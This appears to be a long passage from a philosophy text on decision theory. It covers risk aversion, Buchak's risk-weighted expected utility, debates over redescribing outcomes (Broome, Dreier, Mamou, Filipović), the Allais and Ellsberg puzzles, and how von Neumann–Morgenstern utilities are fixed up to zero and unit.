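A person is risk averse, in the usual technical sense, if she always likes getting a lottery's average payout for certain at least as much as the lottery itself. Baccelli (2017) calls this weak risk aversion in *Risk attitudes in axiomatic decision theory*. The definition describes a pattern of choice, but quite different attitudes can produce this pattern, and they belong in different places in the theory.

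Someone who refuses a gamble may just get less out of each further pound. The philosopher Bengt Hansson imagined a professional gambler who won't exchange his copy of a favourite book for an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst tells him that he is risk averse. The gambler replies that he has trained himself out of that, and that a second and third copy are almost worthless to him. *What is Risk Aversion?* (2016) uses the story to separate the falling value of extra goods from dislike of risk. The expected utility formula can already describe the gambler. If no copies have utility 0, one copy might have utility 10 and three copies 11, which makes the exchange worth only 5.5. Bernoulli's logarithm worked in the same way. But the Allais preferences contradict the formula whatever the utilities of the three sums, so the falling value of money can't explain them.

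The falling value of extra money also does not easily explain ordinary caution about small bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about a person who, at any level of wealth, would refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or win $110. If she maximises expected utility, she must also refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $1000 or win any sum, however large. Her refusals at every level of wealth imply that the value of an extra dollar falls by more than an eleventh over every $210, so even an endless supply of further dollars adds only a finite amount of utility. Hardly anyone is that cautious about large bets, so people who refuse the small one presumably have some other reason.

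Another possible reason is that she dislikes the feelings that come with risk, such as the frustration after D. Those feelings are part of what happens to her, so they can be included in the outcomes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* tests this explanation with a person near the end of her life. The draw will take place after her death, the money will go to her children, and nobody will tell them how they came to receive it. No one will be frustrated, yet she might still prefer B to A and C to D.

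If she does, she cares about risk itself. She thinks it is bad to gamble with her children's money when she could have given them £1000 for certain. To put this into the outcomes, we add "having taken an avoidable risk" to everything that can happen after D. A and B need no such addition, because the first choice has no safe option. The addition lowers D's utility whichever ball comes out, so D's expected utility is 10.09 minus the full reduction, and any reduction above 0.09 units makes C better. The reduction for frustration had to be a hundred times as large because it applied only when the blue ball came out.

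There are other ways to include such an attitude in what she values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson use Jeffrey's theory and assign desirability to propositions about what would have happened. Getting nothing can then be worse if the other option would have guaranteed a payout. *What is Risk Aversion?* assigns desirability to chances as well. A 50% chance of £1000 then need not be worth half as much as £1000, and removing the last 1% risk of getting nothing (C instead of D) can matter more than cutting the risk from 81% to 80% (A instead of B).

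### A rule that weights the worse results

One can instead leave the outcomes as sums of money and change how the theory combines their utilities. Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, prefers this for features such as certainty and hope. Certainty belongs to an option as a whole, since C is certain only because of what it pays on all three colours. Faria thinks writing "certain" into each separate outcome hides this.

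Schwarz says in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes* that the dispute is largely verbal, because economists and philosophers want different things from a theory of utility. Economists want to derive laws of supply and demand, so they define utility over material goods, and on that definition the mother and the guest do violate the theory. Philosophers usually want a general account of how goals and beliefs lead to action, and see no reason to leave manners and fairness out of the goals. This explains much of the disagreement, but the philosopher Lara Buchak shares the philosophers' aims and still wants a different rule.

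In *Risk and Rationality* (2013) Buchak sets out risk-weighted expected utility. The rule lists an option's outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, and values the option at

REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(P(xᵢ or better)) · (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁))

where the sum runs from the second-worst outcome to the best. She is sure of getting at least the worst outcome, so it counts in full. Each step up from there counts according to r, her risk function, applied to the probability of getting at least that far. The risk function rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², she gives less weight to improvements, and proportionally least to those she is unlikely to get.

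Suppose she values every pound as much as the last, so that the three prizes have utilities 0, 10 and 12, and suppose r(p) = p². For the first choice,

REU(A) = 0.2² × 10 = 0.40 and REU(B) = 0.19² × 12 ≈ 0.43.

For the second, C is worth 10, since it has only one outcome, and

REU(D) = 0.99² × 10 + 0.19² × 2 ≈ 9.87.

She prefers B to A and C to D, with no frustration in the outcomes and no fall in the value of money. Not everyone with this risk function will have these preferences. If the utility of £1200 were 11 instead of 12, B would be worth 0.397 and she would narrowly prefer A.

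The rule uses separate functions for two attitudes that ordinary expected utility has to express with one. Hansson's gambler has a utility function that flattens out after the first copy and a risk function r(p) = p. A miser who enjoys each pound equally but hates to gamble has a straight utility function and a curved risk function.

### Translating the rule back

Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. A blog post, *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), gives the construction. It replaces each outcome with a pair consisting of the outcome and the act that led to it, such as "£1000 from D". The utility of the pair is the utility of getting the same outcome for certain, multiplied by

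s = [r(P(this or better)) − r(P(better than this))] / P(this).

The multipliers for D are as follows, again with r(p) = p².

| Outcome of D | Probability | Utility if certain | Multiplier | Utility as a result of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.99 | 0 |
| £1000 | 0.80 | 10 | 1.18 | 11.8 |
| £1200 | 0.19 | 12 | 0.19 | 2.28 |

The ordinary expected utility of the last column is 0.8 × 11.8 + 0.19 × 2.28, or about 9.87, the same value Buchak's rule gave. On the blog post's interpretation, a cautious person who wins the top prize knows that she was lucky, so the prize is worth less to her than the same sum for certain.

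Pettigrew wants to keep the rule of maximising expected utility because he thinks the value of an act should be an estimate of the utility it will bring. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, illustrates his argument with two bets on a fair coin, one paying 100 units on heads and the other 100 on tails. An expected utility maximiser values each bet at 50, and someone with the risk function r(p) = p² values each at 25. Whichever way the coin lands, the squared errors of these estimates add up to 5,000 for the first person and 6,250 for the second. Buchak replies that the second person is therefore a worse estimator of utilities, but won't necessarily choose an act that is worse than some alternative in every state.

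Buchak had expected any translation of this kind to fail. If each pair of an outcome and an act can have any utility, almost any set of numbers will fit a person's choices. If a pair's utility depends on the outcome's rank, the result can be inconsistent, because two events that bring equally good outcomes can be ranked in either order. In her example, with the same risk function, such outcomes get multipliers of 1.2 and 0.9 in one order and 1.0 and 1.3 in the other. Pettigrew groups equally good outcomes and gives both a multiplier of 1.1. Buchak accepts that this solves the problem.

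She also held that decision theory describes the choice of means to ends, and that "£1000 from D" mixes a means with an end. The blog post replies with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Someone may reasonably think it worse to kill a prisoner themselves than for a firing squad to do it, so they care about the act as well as the death. That seems a fair answer about killing, but it is less clear that anyone cares in this way about which lottery their £1000 came from.

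Buchak's remaining objection is harder to answer. In the table, £1200 from D has a much lower utility than £1000 from D, which is odd for someone who likes money. The ranking also depends on where we put the zero. Subtracting 10 from all the original utilities should change nothing, and her preferences among A, B, C and D do stay the same. But the three prizes now have utilities of −10, 0 and 2, and multiplying as before gives −19.9 for £0 from D, 0 for £1000 and 0.38 for £1200, so the £1200 now ranks above the £1000. If there is a fact about which of the two she would rather have, Pettigrew's numbers don't capture it. They reproduce her choices between acts, but we can't treat them as measures of how much she values each result, as we could with the figures for fairness and frustration.

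## How far redescription may go, and what it costs

The mother cared about fairness and the guest about manners, so it was reasonable to write those concerns into their outcomes. But the method of splitting outcomes doesn't require a real concern. If any difference at all may separate two outcomes, no pattern of choice can violate the axioms.

### Any pattern of choice can pass

Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. She violates transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. No utilities can describe her choices, because u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A).

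We can remove the cycle by replacing A with two outcomes, "A chosen over B" and "A refused for C". If we assign a utility of 4 to "A chosen over B", 3 to B, 2 to C, and 1 to "A refused for C", then she always chose the outcome with the higher utility.

Any set of choices can be made to maximise utility if we redescribe the options. We add to the description of each option the whole menu it was on, then give utility 1 to whatever the person takes from that menu and 0 to the rest. Baccelli and Mongin find complaints about such redescription in the early debates over Allais. The decision analyst Howard Raiffa protested in 1968 that "no longer is zero the same as zero", and the psychologist Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that without limits on redescription the theory is empty, both as a description of behaviour and as a guide to it.

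Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, compares a sensible cycle of preferences with a silly one. Broome's character Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. Turning them down for Rome would not be cowardly, because visiting Rome is cultured. Herb is an investor whose sole aim is a high return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen but likes it when the alternative is Renault.

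Maurice's cycle disappears if we count staying home out of cowardice and staying home innocently as different outcomes, but Herb's disappears just as easily if we count the Fiat as a different outcome depending on the share offered alongside it. This is awkward for moderate Humeanism, which holds that no preference is irrational by itself and that only inconsistent sets of preferences are. If relabelling outcomes can make every set consistent, the view permits any set of preferences.

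### Differences that justify a preference

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome holds that two outcomes are distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. An alternative rule lets people split outcomes as they like, but requires them to be indifferent between the resulting outcomes unless a justifier separates them. Broome regards the two rules as essentially the same.

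Under the second rule, Herb must be indifferent between Fiat with Renault as the alternative and Fiat with Volkswagen as the alternative, so both have the same utility. But his choices require Fiat with Renault as the alternative to have a higher utility than Renault, Renault a higher utility than Volkswagen, and Volkswagen a higher utility than Fiat with Volkswagen as the alternative. No numbers satisfy all these conditions, so he is irrational after all. Maurice does not count as irrational, provided that staying at home really is cowardly when he could have gone to the mountains. On Broome's view, cowardice makes an outcome worse, and anything that changes how good an outcome is can be a justifier.

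Broome uses this against the moderate Humean, in an argument that Mamou (2018) sets out in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Rational preferences must be transitive. Maurice seems rational but also seems to violate transitivity, so we redescribe his outcomes. If we may always redescribe, transitivity excludes nothing. To prevent this, we must either forbid some splits or sometimes require indifference. But a Humean cannot say that reason requires someone to be indifferent between two things, because that means calling a particular preference irrational whatever the person's other preferences are. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

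His rule needs a list of justifiers, and it is hard to see how anyone could write one. Filipović imagines a second Maurice, who knows that if he stays at home he will watch a documentary about mountains. He would feel silly watching it after refusing to climb one, so he prefers mountaineering to staying at home. If feeling silly justifies this preference, we need a reason to exclude Herb's hatred of certain pairings, which is also an unpleasant feeling caused by an alternative. If it doesn't, Maurice can ask why he should ignore something he minds. Filipović suspects that Broome would reject the split, but isn't sure, and thinks we can't tell whether the outcome has become worse until we have decided whether the preference makes sense.

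Baccelli and Mongin point out that "makes it rational" is also ambiguous. It could mean only that the guest's choice of cake coheres with her other preferences, given that she values politeness. It could also mean that politeness was appropriate at that table, which raises the question of what justifies manners at all. Broome needs something closer to the second meaning, since redescription makes coherence too easy to achieve. The philosopher James Dreier (1996) raises a further difficulty, which is that a good reason somebody might have had for a set of choices need not be the reason this person had. If the guest took the small piece by mistake, the existence of manners does not make her choices consistent.

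### Testing the person's own description

Dreier proposes a test that relies on the person's own preferences. If Maurice ranks innocent staying at home above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, then transitivity requires him to rank innocent staying at home above mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because staying at home is cowardly whenever the alternative is mountaineering. But he can imagine it, and ask himself which he would want if cowardice didn't come into it. If he would still want to go mountaineering, his preferences are intransitive even when innocent and cowardly staying at home count as different outcomes.

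Filipović objects that Herb could pass this test. He likes Fiat when it is offered beside Renault, so he may well say that he prefers Fiat in that setting to Volkswagen, and his choices would still look circular. Mamou objects that the test can also fail someone whose preferences seem reasonable. Her example is Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. Mauricette loves skiing, loves Rome more, and prefers home to Rome only because going to Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She need not prefer any version of home to the mountains, so she fails Maurice's test. One can reply that the outcome to split in her case is Rome, and that the test should be whether she prefers Rome without homesickness to home. Mamou anticipates a reply of this kind, but thinks it makes the test too demanding, since people would have to check many imaginary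 comparisons before they could call themselves rational.

Mamou's own reply to Broome is that decision theory takes the description of the problem as given. A textbook example about bets on the colour of a ball assumes that the person betting cares about the money and not about the beauty of the colour. If she does care about the colour, the table of outcomes leaves out something that matters to her, and the theory can't yet be used to judge whether she is rational. Similarly, Maurice is irrational if he says that "home, Rome, mountains" covers everything he cares about, but not if he says that only the list with two kinds of staying at home does, and he can't say both. On this view, moderate Humeanism is a claim about preferences over outcomes that have already been described, so it neither allows nor forbids limits on description, and Broome's argument fails at the step where the Humean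 has to reject them.

We would need a separate theory of representation to decide which description is right. Mamou illustrates this need with a problem from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone, but prefer a one-third chance that nobody dies to the certainty that 400 die. The two pairs of options involve the same numbers of dead and living. We can call these preferences inconsistent only if we have already decided that "saved" and "not dead" describe the same outcome.

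This protects the Humean within decision theory by moving the difficulty to the theory of representation, where, as Mamou partly concedes, an argument against Humeanism might still succeed. Filipović argues that if the description must include whatever the person finds relevant, Herb will insist on including the pairings. A ban on features of the form "offered beside Volkswagen" would not stop him, since he could cite Italy's subordination to Germany in the Second World War as a reason to expect less of Fiat whenever a German share is the alternative. And if the theory of representation rules out his description anyway, it determines who is rational by restricting what people may care about.

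However, Herb's case is less damaging than it looks. In the story, he wants only a high return. A Fiat share earns the same whichever share was offered beside it, so the two Fiats are equally good by his own standard, and a Humean can fault his preferences as intransitive without appealing to any outside standard. If he would instead give up part of his return to avoid holding Fiat after refusing Volkswagen, then return is not his only aim, and the Humean can call him odd but consistent. But she then can't show that anyone is inconsistent from three choices alone.

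Schwarz accepts in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that the rule of maximising expected utility excludes no behaviour by itself, because for any behaviour we can imagine an agent whose basic desire is to behave in just that way. He doesn't regard this as a defect, since many respectable scientific theories also have testable consequences only when combined with other assumptions. For example, we have good evidence that players in a world chess championship want to win and know where the pieces are, and with those assumptions the rule does exclude some moves.

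The mother's fairness can be tested in this way too. Suppose a fair toss adds 1 unit to the 9 for Abbie's getting the treat and the 10 for Ben's. The toss is then worth 10.5. If tossing means waiting until the treat is stale, which lowers its value by 2 units, the toss is worth 8.5 and she should give the treat to Ben. If she tosses anyway, the figure of 1 unit was wrong. A redescription has content as long as the same concern, at the same size, has to account for her other choices, but it explains nothing if a new concern is invented for each choice.

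### What a redescription explains

Baccelli and Mongin think it is not enough to limit which outcomes may be split. In their view, a redescription should also connect with a worked-out theory of the feature it appeals to, and the axiom that the puzzling choice seemed to violate should, when applied to the new outcomes, imply that choice rather than merely be consistent with it.

The guest with the cake shows the difference. Once we split the medium piece into two outcomes, the smaller set no longer contains what she took from the larger, so the contraction property holds only because it has nothing to apply to. Baccelli and Mongin then try a theory by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura, in which a norm removes the forbidden options from each menu and the person chooses among the rest. With three pieces, the norm permits the small and the medium, and with two it permits only the small. This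 connects the example with a general theory, but the adapted contraction property still doesn't constrain her choice from two pieces, because the norm now forbids the medium one. The rule "take the biggest piece that manners allow" predicts both choices, but the prediction comes from her taste for cake and her manners, not from the contraction property.

They judge the Allais case a failure because the theories of regret that satisfy the sure-thing principle can't produce the choices, and the theories of disappointment that produce them violate it. A redescriber can reply that the principle is violated when outcomes are described as sums of money, but holds again once each outcome includes any disappointment with the sum. But it then holds in the same empty way as with the cake. Two options that both pay 100 million francs on most of the balls no longer have the same outcome on those balls,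 because 100 million disappoints someone whose option had a higher average payout, so the options have no common part to set aside.

In a puzzle Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds one red ball and two others, each of which is black or yellow. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference suggests that they think red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the opposite, so no credences fit both.

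The redescription here changes the states. The balls are numbered, and ball 1 is red. The colours of balls 2 and 3 are now one uncertainty, and the number drawn is another. Suppose all three numbers are equally likely, and so are the four ways of colouring balls 2 and 3. For each colouring, a bet has a definite chance of winning.

| Bet | Two black (1/4) | One of each (1/2) | Two yellow (1/4) | Average chance | Average square root of chance |
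|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.58 |
| Black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.49 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.82 |

Someone who averages the chances is indifferent within each pair of bets, but someone who takes the square root of each chance before averaging dislikes a spread of chances and makes both of Ellsberg's choices. Several published theories have this two-stage form. Baccelli and Mongin count it as close to a success because each stage by itself obeys the sure-thing principle non-trivially, and for suitable values the formula implies the choices. But the monetary outcomes are unchanged, and the formula as a whole is no longer expected utility. The case supports describing a decision problem carefully more than it supports splitting outcomes to keep the old rule.

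### Keeping outcomes coarse

Filipović would stop splitting outcomes according to what else was on offer. He describes outcomes as things a person can choose, exchange and end up with regardless of the alternatives. In Maurice's case, these are home, Rome and the mountains. The description can still include some history, such as whether money was stolen, because that doesn't depend on the alternatives. Maurice's preferences are then cyclic, and Filipović accepts that they are rational. On this view, transitivity holds in some domains but fails where people have good reasons that apply only to particular pairs of options.

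Part of Filipović's case concerns the money pump, the standard argument that cyclic preferences are irrational because a trader can exploit them. Suppose Maurice has a mountaineering trip. He pays £1 to swap it for Rome and another £1 to swap Rome for staying at home. The trader then offers him the mountains again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays a third pound and is back where he began, £3 poorer. His preferences over finely described outcomes were transitive throughout, but they did not protect him. Filipović concludes that the argument supports transitivity only for coarsely described outcomes, which are the ones the counterexamples to transitivity involve.

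Broome thinks this treatment of Maurice is unfair, like stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him. His complaint seems right if the utilities are 4 for innocent staying at home, 3 for Rome, 2 for the mountains and 1 for cowardly staying at home. Each purchase raises Maurice's utility by 1. He loses when the trader's offer turns innocent staying at home into cowardly staying at home, a drop from 4 to 1, and consistent preferences cannot prevent another person from making things worse. Filipović answers that the trader has no secret knowledge or other unfair advantage, and that an argument meant to show the practical value of transitivity should cover exactly this kind of trade.

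If Maurice can't maximise, he needs another way to choose. Filipović suggests rules such as satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's name for taking the first acceptable option. If all three holidays are acceptable, Maurice takes the first one he hears of and doesn't cycle among them. Filipović presents this as a sketch and leaves open which rule suits which situation. The proposal limits utility theory, because no utility function, not even an ordinal one, can represent a cycle among coarse outcomes. It also gives no reason to treat Herb's cycle differently from Maurice's. Explaining why a cycle is excusable in one domain and not the other will take a judgment about reasons much like the one Broome wanted for justifiers.

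### Impossible lotteries and impossible acts

Even a redescription that everyone accepts makes utilities harder to measure. Nobody doubts that the mother may care about fairness, so one outcome can be "Abbie gets the treat without a chance process" and another "Ben gets the treat without a chance process". Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives utilities from preferences among lotteries, and it requires her to rank every lottery over the outcomes, including an even chance of these two. That lottery would have to produce one of the two outcomes, but it can't produce either because it is itself a chance process. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls such a lottery logically impossible.

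The axiom the mother violates depends on how we treat the impossible lottery. If she has no attitude to it, she violates Completeness, which requires her to rank any two lotteries. If we use her attitude to an ordinary coin toss in its place, she violates Independence, which requires a preference between two prizes to persist when we mix each, in the same proportion, with a third. She prefers giving the treat to Ben to giving it to Abbie. If we mix both options equally with "Ben gets it", Independence requires her to prefer Ben for certain to an even chance of either child, but she prefers the toss. We could also assign the impossible lottery the average, 9.5. The axioms would then hold formally, but we would have chosen the figure ourselves, and there is no reason why anyone's attitudes to impossible things should be transitive, continuous or independent.

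Outcomes that include a chance process cause the same trouble. Suppose Ben winning a fair toss is worth 11, giving him the treat directly is worth 10, and giving no one the treat is worth 0. To check the 11, we would ask whether she is indifferent between giving Ben the treat and a lottery with a 10/11 chance of "Ben wins a fair toss" and a 1/11 chance of no treat. No such lottery exists, because any lottery that could end with Ben winning a fair toss would be equally likely to end with Abbie winning it.

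In Savage's theory, the problem arises with acts. With two states, heads and tails, and four outcomes (each child gets the treat either directly or by winning the toss), there are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to assign an outcome to each state, and his axioms require the mother to rank them all. Only four make sense: giving the treat to Abbie, giving it to Ben, and letting the coin decide with heads for one child or for the other. The other 12 include the constant act on which Ben wins the fair toss whichever way the coin lands. Savage would use that act to find out how much she values Ben's winning, but it is a contradiction. Broome uses the term "rectangular field assumption" for the requirement that every assignment of outcomes to states be available for ranking. The assumption already required the walker with the umbrella to rank strange acts she could not perform, and once outcomes mention how they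 came about, it also requires people to rank acts that could not exist.

The mother might still imagine them, as Dreier asks Maurice to imagine an impossible choice. Filipović notes that Savage's constant acts are a precedent for such comparisons, since people can rarely choose them either. But the mother would have to picture a fair toss that Abbie could not win, which is harder than picturing a day at home without its cowardice, as Maurice has to.

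Letting people care about anything also undermines a well-known argument for the expected utility rule. That argument combines von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem with the claim that anyone who violates their axioms will make a series of choices that leaves her worse off than she could have been. Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, observes that both parts fail if people may care about anything. The lotteries the theorem requires may not exist, and the series of choices requires the same outcome to occur at several points, which is impossible if outcomes include how the person reached them.

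Schwarz suggests a repair that starts with an agent who cares only about how much money she ends up with. For her the lotteries are all possible, and if she violates the axioms, a series of offers can make her lose money she could have kept. So the right rule for her ranks lotteries over money by expected utility. If one general rule connects belief, desire and choice for everyone, it must agree with expected utility in her case, and expected utility is plausibly the simplest rule that does. Schwarz offers this argument tentatively, and even if it succeeds, it supports only the rule and gives us no way to find the mother's numbers.

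### Disjunctions in place of lotteries

Jeffrey's theory avoids the contradiction because it builds prospects with "or". "Abbie gets the treat directly or Ben gets the treat directly" is a possible proposition. It is true if either thing happens, and it includes no device that picks between them. The whole is consistent as long as each part is. If the mother's credence is 0.1 that she will give the treat directly to Abbie and 0.3 that she will give it directly to Ben, the disjunction has a desirability of (0.1 × 9 + 0.3 × 10) / 0.4 = 9.75. That lies between 9 and 10, as it should. Her liking for the coin toss doesn't conflict with this, because the toss is a different proposition with its own desirability.

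Ramsey's gambles might still be usable too. If the gamble "*a* if *N* is true, *b* if it isn't" is read as an act, it is impossible whenever *a* rules out anyone performing such an act. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests reading it as a conditional proposition instead.

Jeffrey's solution has its own problems. An experimenter can set the odds of a lottery, but the weights in a disjunction are the mother's own credences, and her ranking of disjunctions is even further from anything she could choose. According to Mongin and Baccelli, Bolker and Jeffrey admitted that they could justify one of Bolker's axioms, Impartiality, only by its use in deriving probabilities.

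The theory also does not determine which splits are legitimate. Mamou considers whether it removes Maurice's problem by giving "home" a single desirability, the average of the cowardly and innocent versions. If Maurice thinks the two equally likely, that average is 2.5, between Rome at 3 and the mountains at 2, and there is no cycle. But when someone offers him home or the mountains, he knows that staying at home would be cowardly, so the relevant figure is 1, and it is still an open question whether he may count the cowardice.

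Some concerns can't be expressed using the propositions in Jeffrey's original theory. Bradley and Stefánsson had to add propositions about what would have happened, because the theory can't easily represent the Allais preferences without them.

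## Fixing utility up to a zero point and a unit

Once we have settled how to describe the outcomes, a person's preferences determine her utility function except for its zero point and unit, provided they meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. To avoid impossible lotteries, we can follow *Preference*, a chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, and imagine someone, Nora, who cares only about the prizes she gets. She can win nothing, £100 or £1000.

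In the early twentieth century, ordinalists such as the economist Vilfredo Pareto held that choices are the only secure evidence about utility, and that choices reveal only how a person ranks the options. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also relied on preferences, but included preferences between lotteries.

### The axioms

In the version that *Preference* gives, there are five conditions, where A, B and C can be prizes or lotteries.

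- Completeness: for any A and B, the person prefers A, prefers B, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C, and the same goes for indifference.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some lottery between A and C is better than B, and some other lottery between A and C is worse than B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a lottery that gives A with some chance and otherwise C to one that gives B with the same chance and otherwise C. If she is indifferent between A and B, she is indifferent between the two lotteries.
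- Reduction: she is indifferent between two lotteries that give the same prizes with the same overall chances, even if one of them takes more stages to do it.

Anyone who makes the Allais choices with known chances violates Independence. Continuity also has critics, though it can sound worse than it is. If Nora prefers £1000 to £100 and £100 to being killed, Continuity requires her to accept some chance of death, perhaps a tiny one, for an extra £900. She accepts such a chance whenever she crosses a road to collect a bigger prize.

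### Building the scale

We can give the best prize, £1000, a utility of 1 and the worst, nothing, a utility of 0. We then offer Nora a choice between £100 for certain and a ticket that pays £1000 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Suppose she turns the ticket down when p is 10%, takes it when p is 50%, and is indifferent when p is 25%. At 25%, the ticket has an expected utility of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25, so £100 also gets a utility of 0.25.

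This needs all five axioms. Completeness and Transitivity let us rank any finite list of prizes from worst to best, which gives the two ends of the scale. Completeness also means that Nora has an answer whenever we offer her a ticket.

Independence implies that a bigger chance of £1000 is always better. We can arrange the draw so that a 30% ticket and a 20% ticket both win on the same 20% of the numbers and both lose on the same 70%. On the other 10%, the 30% ticket pays £1000 and the 20% ticket pays nothing. Nora prefers £1000 to nothing, so by Independence she prefers the 30% ticket. As p rises from 0 to 1, she can therefore switch from the sure £100 to the ticket only once.

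Continuity ensures that she is indifferent at the switching point. Suppose instead that she preferred the ticket there to £100. By Continuity, we could mix a small extra chance of nothing into the ticket and she would still prefer it to £100. But its chance of £1000 would then be below the switching point, where she doesn't prefer the ticket. If she preferred the £100 at the switching point, mixing in a small extra chance of £1000 would lead to a similar contradiction.

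Independence and Reduction then extend the scale to more complicated lotteries. Suppose a ticket has a 30% chance of £1000, a 50% chance of £100 and a 20% chance of nothing. Since Nora is indifferent between £100 and a 25% chance of £1000, by Independence we can replace the £100 prize with that chance without making the ticket any better or worse for her. She now has two ways to win £1000, and by Reduction only the total chance matters, which is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.425. She therefore prefers the original ticket to a simple 40% chance of £1000, although the original pays £350 on average and the simple one pays £400.

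The ticket's expected utility is also 0.425. Every lottery over the three prizes reduces to some chance of £1000 in the same way, and Nora prefers a bigger chance, so she ranks the lotteries by expected utility.

The two prizes we start from need not be the best and the worst. *Preference* also shows how to assign a utility to a prize better than both. If Nora is indifferent between £1000 for certain and a 50% chance of £5000, then 1 = 0.5 × u(£5000), so £5000 has a utility of 2. For an outcome worse than both, suppose she is indifferent between winning nothing and a gamble with a one-third chance of £1000 and a two-thirds chance of losing £100. Then 0 = 1/3 + 2/3 × u(losing £100), so the loss has a utility of −0.5. The method fails only if she is indifferent between all the prizes, since we then have no pair to start from. In that case, any constant function represents her preferences.

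*Preference* argues that we can find Nora's utilities by assuming that she maximises expected utility, though this may look circular. It says that we are running the rule backwards, and that measuring anything we can't observe directly takes some assumption about how it affects things we can observe. The assumption can be false. If someone prefers £1000 to £100 and £100 to nothing, but also prefers £100 to every lottery between £1000 and nothing, the method finds no utility function for her. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the method works if and only if the preferences satisfy the axioms, so anyone who thinks that people ought to rank lotteries by expected utility has to defend the axioms.

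The method also assumes that Nora believes the chances we quote. If she suspects that the draw is rigged and that a "25%" ticket wins only one time in five, her indifference shows that £100 has a utility of 0.2. Experimenters who use the method on real people face this difficulty and several others.

### Why only the zero and the unit are free

Let u be the function we have built, and let v be any other function whose expectation ranks lotteries as Nora does. She is indifferent between a prize x and a lottery with a chance u(x) of the best prize and otherwise the worst. So v must give x the same value as that lottery:

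v(x) = u(x) · v(best) + [1 − u(x)] · v(worst)

v(x) = [v(best) − v(worst)] · u(x) + v(worst).

The terms v(best) and v(worst) are fixed numbers, so v is just u multiplied by one number and added to another. The multiplier is positive because Nora prefers the best prize to the worst. In the other direction, the expectation of au + b is a times the expectation of u, plus b, so it puts lotteries in the same order whenever a is positive. Mathematicians call au + b, with a positive, a positive affine transformation of u. Nora's preferences therefore leave us two free choices, where to put the zero and how large to make the unit. (Preferences in Jeffrey's theory leave more freedom than this.)

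We are free to choose the unit, so we can multiply the utilities by 4 to remove the fraction. The utilities of £0, £100 and £1000 are then 0, 1 and 4. Nora can now choose between £100 for certain and a 20% chance of £1000.

| Scale | Nothing | £100 | £1000 | 20% chance of £1000 | Chance of £1000 as good as £100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 25% |
| 10u + 5 | 5 | 15 | 45 | 13 | 25% |
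| u squared | 0 | 1 | 16 | 3.2 | 6.25% |

With the original numbers, the sure £100 is worth 1 and the ticket 0.8, so she takes the £100. With 10u + 5, the £100 is worth 15 and the ticket 0.2 × 45 + 0.8 × 5 = 13, so she still takes the £100. Squaring the original numbers keeps the three prizes in order, but the ticket is now worth 3.2 and the £100 only 1. Someone with these utilities would be much more willing to take risks, and would exchange £100 for any chance of £1000 above 6.25%.

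### Which statements survive

A statement about Nora's utilities tells us something about her only if it stays true on every scale that represents her preferences.

| Statement | On the scale 0, 1, 4 | On the scale 5, 15, 45 | True on every scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The step from £100 to £1000 is three times the step from nothing to £100 | 3 against 1 | 30 against 10 | Yes |
| £1000 is four times as good as £100 | 4 against 1 | 45 against 15 | No |
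| The step from £100 to £1000 is 3 | 3 | 30 | No |
| Winning nothing has zero utility | 0 | 5 | No |

Changing the zero or the unit doesn't affect ratios of differences, because these ratios express preferences between lotteries. Saying that the step from £100 to £1000 is three times the step from £0 to £100 means that she is indifferent between £100 and a one-in-four chance of £1000. The claim that she gets less out of each further pound also holds whatever the zero and unit. The first £100 adds 1 and the next £900 add 3, which is a third as much per £100.

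A negative utility means nothing by itself. If we subtract 2 from Nora's utilities of 0, 1 and 4, they become −2, −1 and 2, so £100 has a negative utility although she would be glad to win it. On the original scale, losing £100 has a utility of −2, and adding 3 to every utility makes it 1. But she would still rather win nothing than lose £100, and the loss is still twice as far below winning nothing as a gain of £100 is above it. In this theory, an outcome can be called bad only in comparison with a better one.

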